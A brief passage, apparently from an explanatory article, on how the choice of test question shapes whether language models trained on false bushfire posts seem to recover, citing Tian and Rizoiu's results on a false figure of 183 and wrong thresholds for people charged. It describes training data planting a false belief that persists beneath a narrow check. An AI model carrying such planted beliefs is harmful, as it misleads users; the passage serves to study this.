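The choice of question also affects whether a model appears to be recovering. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models gradually stopped giving the false figure of 183, so a test of their confidence in that number would have suggested that they were recovering. But the researchers also checked whether each reply put the number of people charged above 50 and above 100, both of which are wrong. Over the same period, wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, compared with 48 of 96 for models trained on corrected posts.
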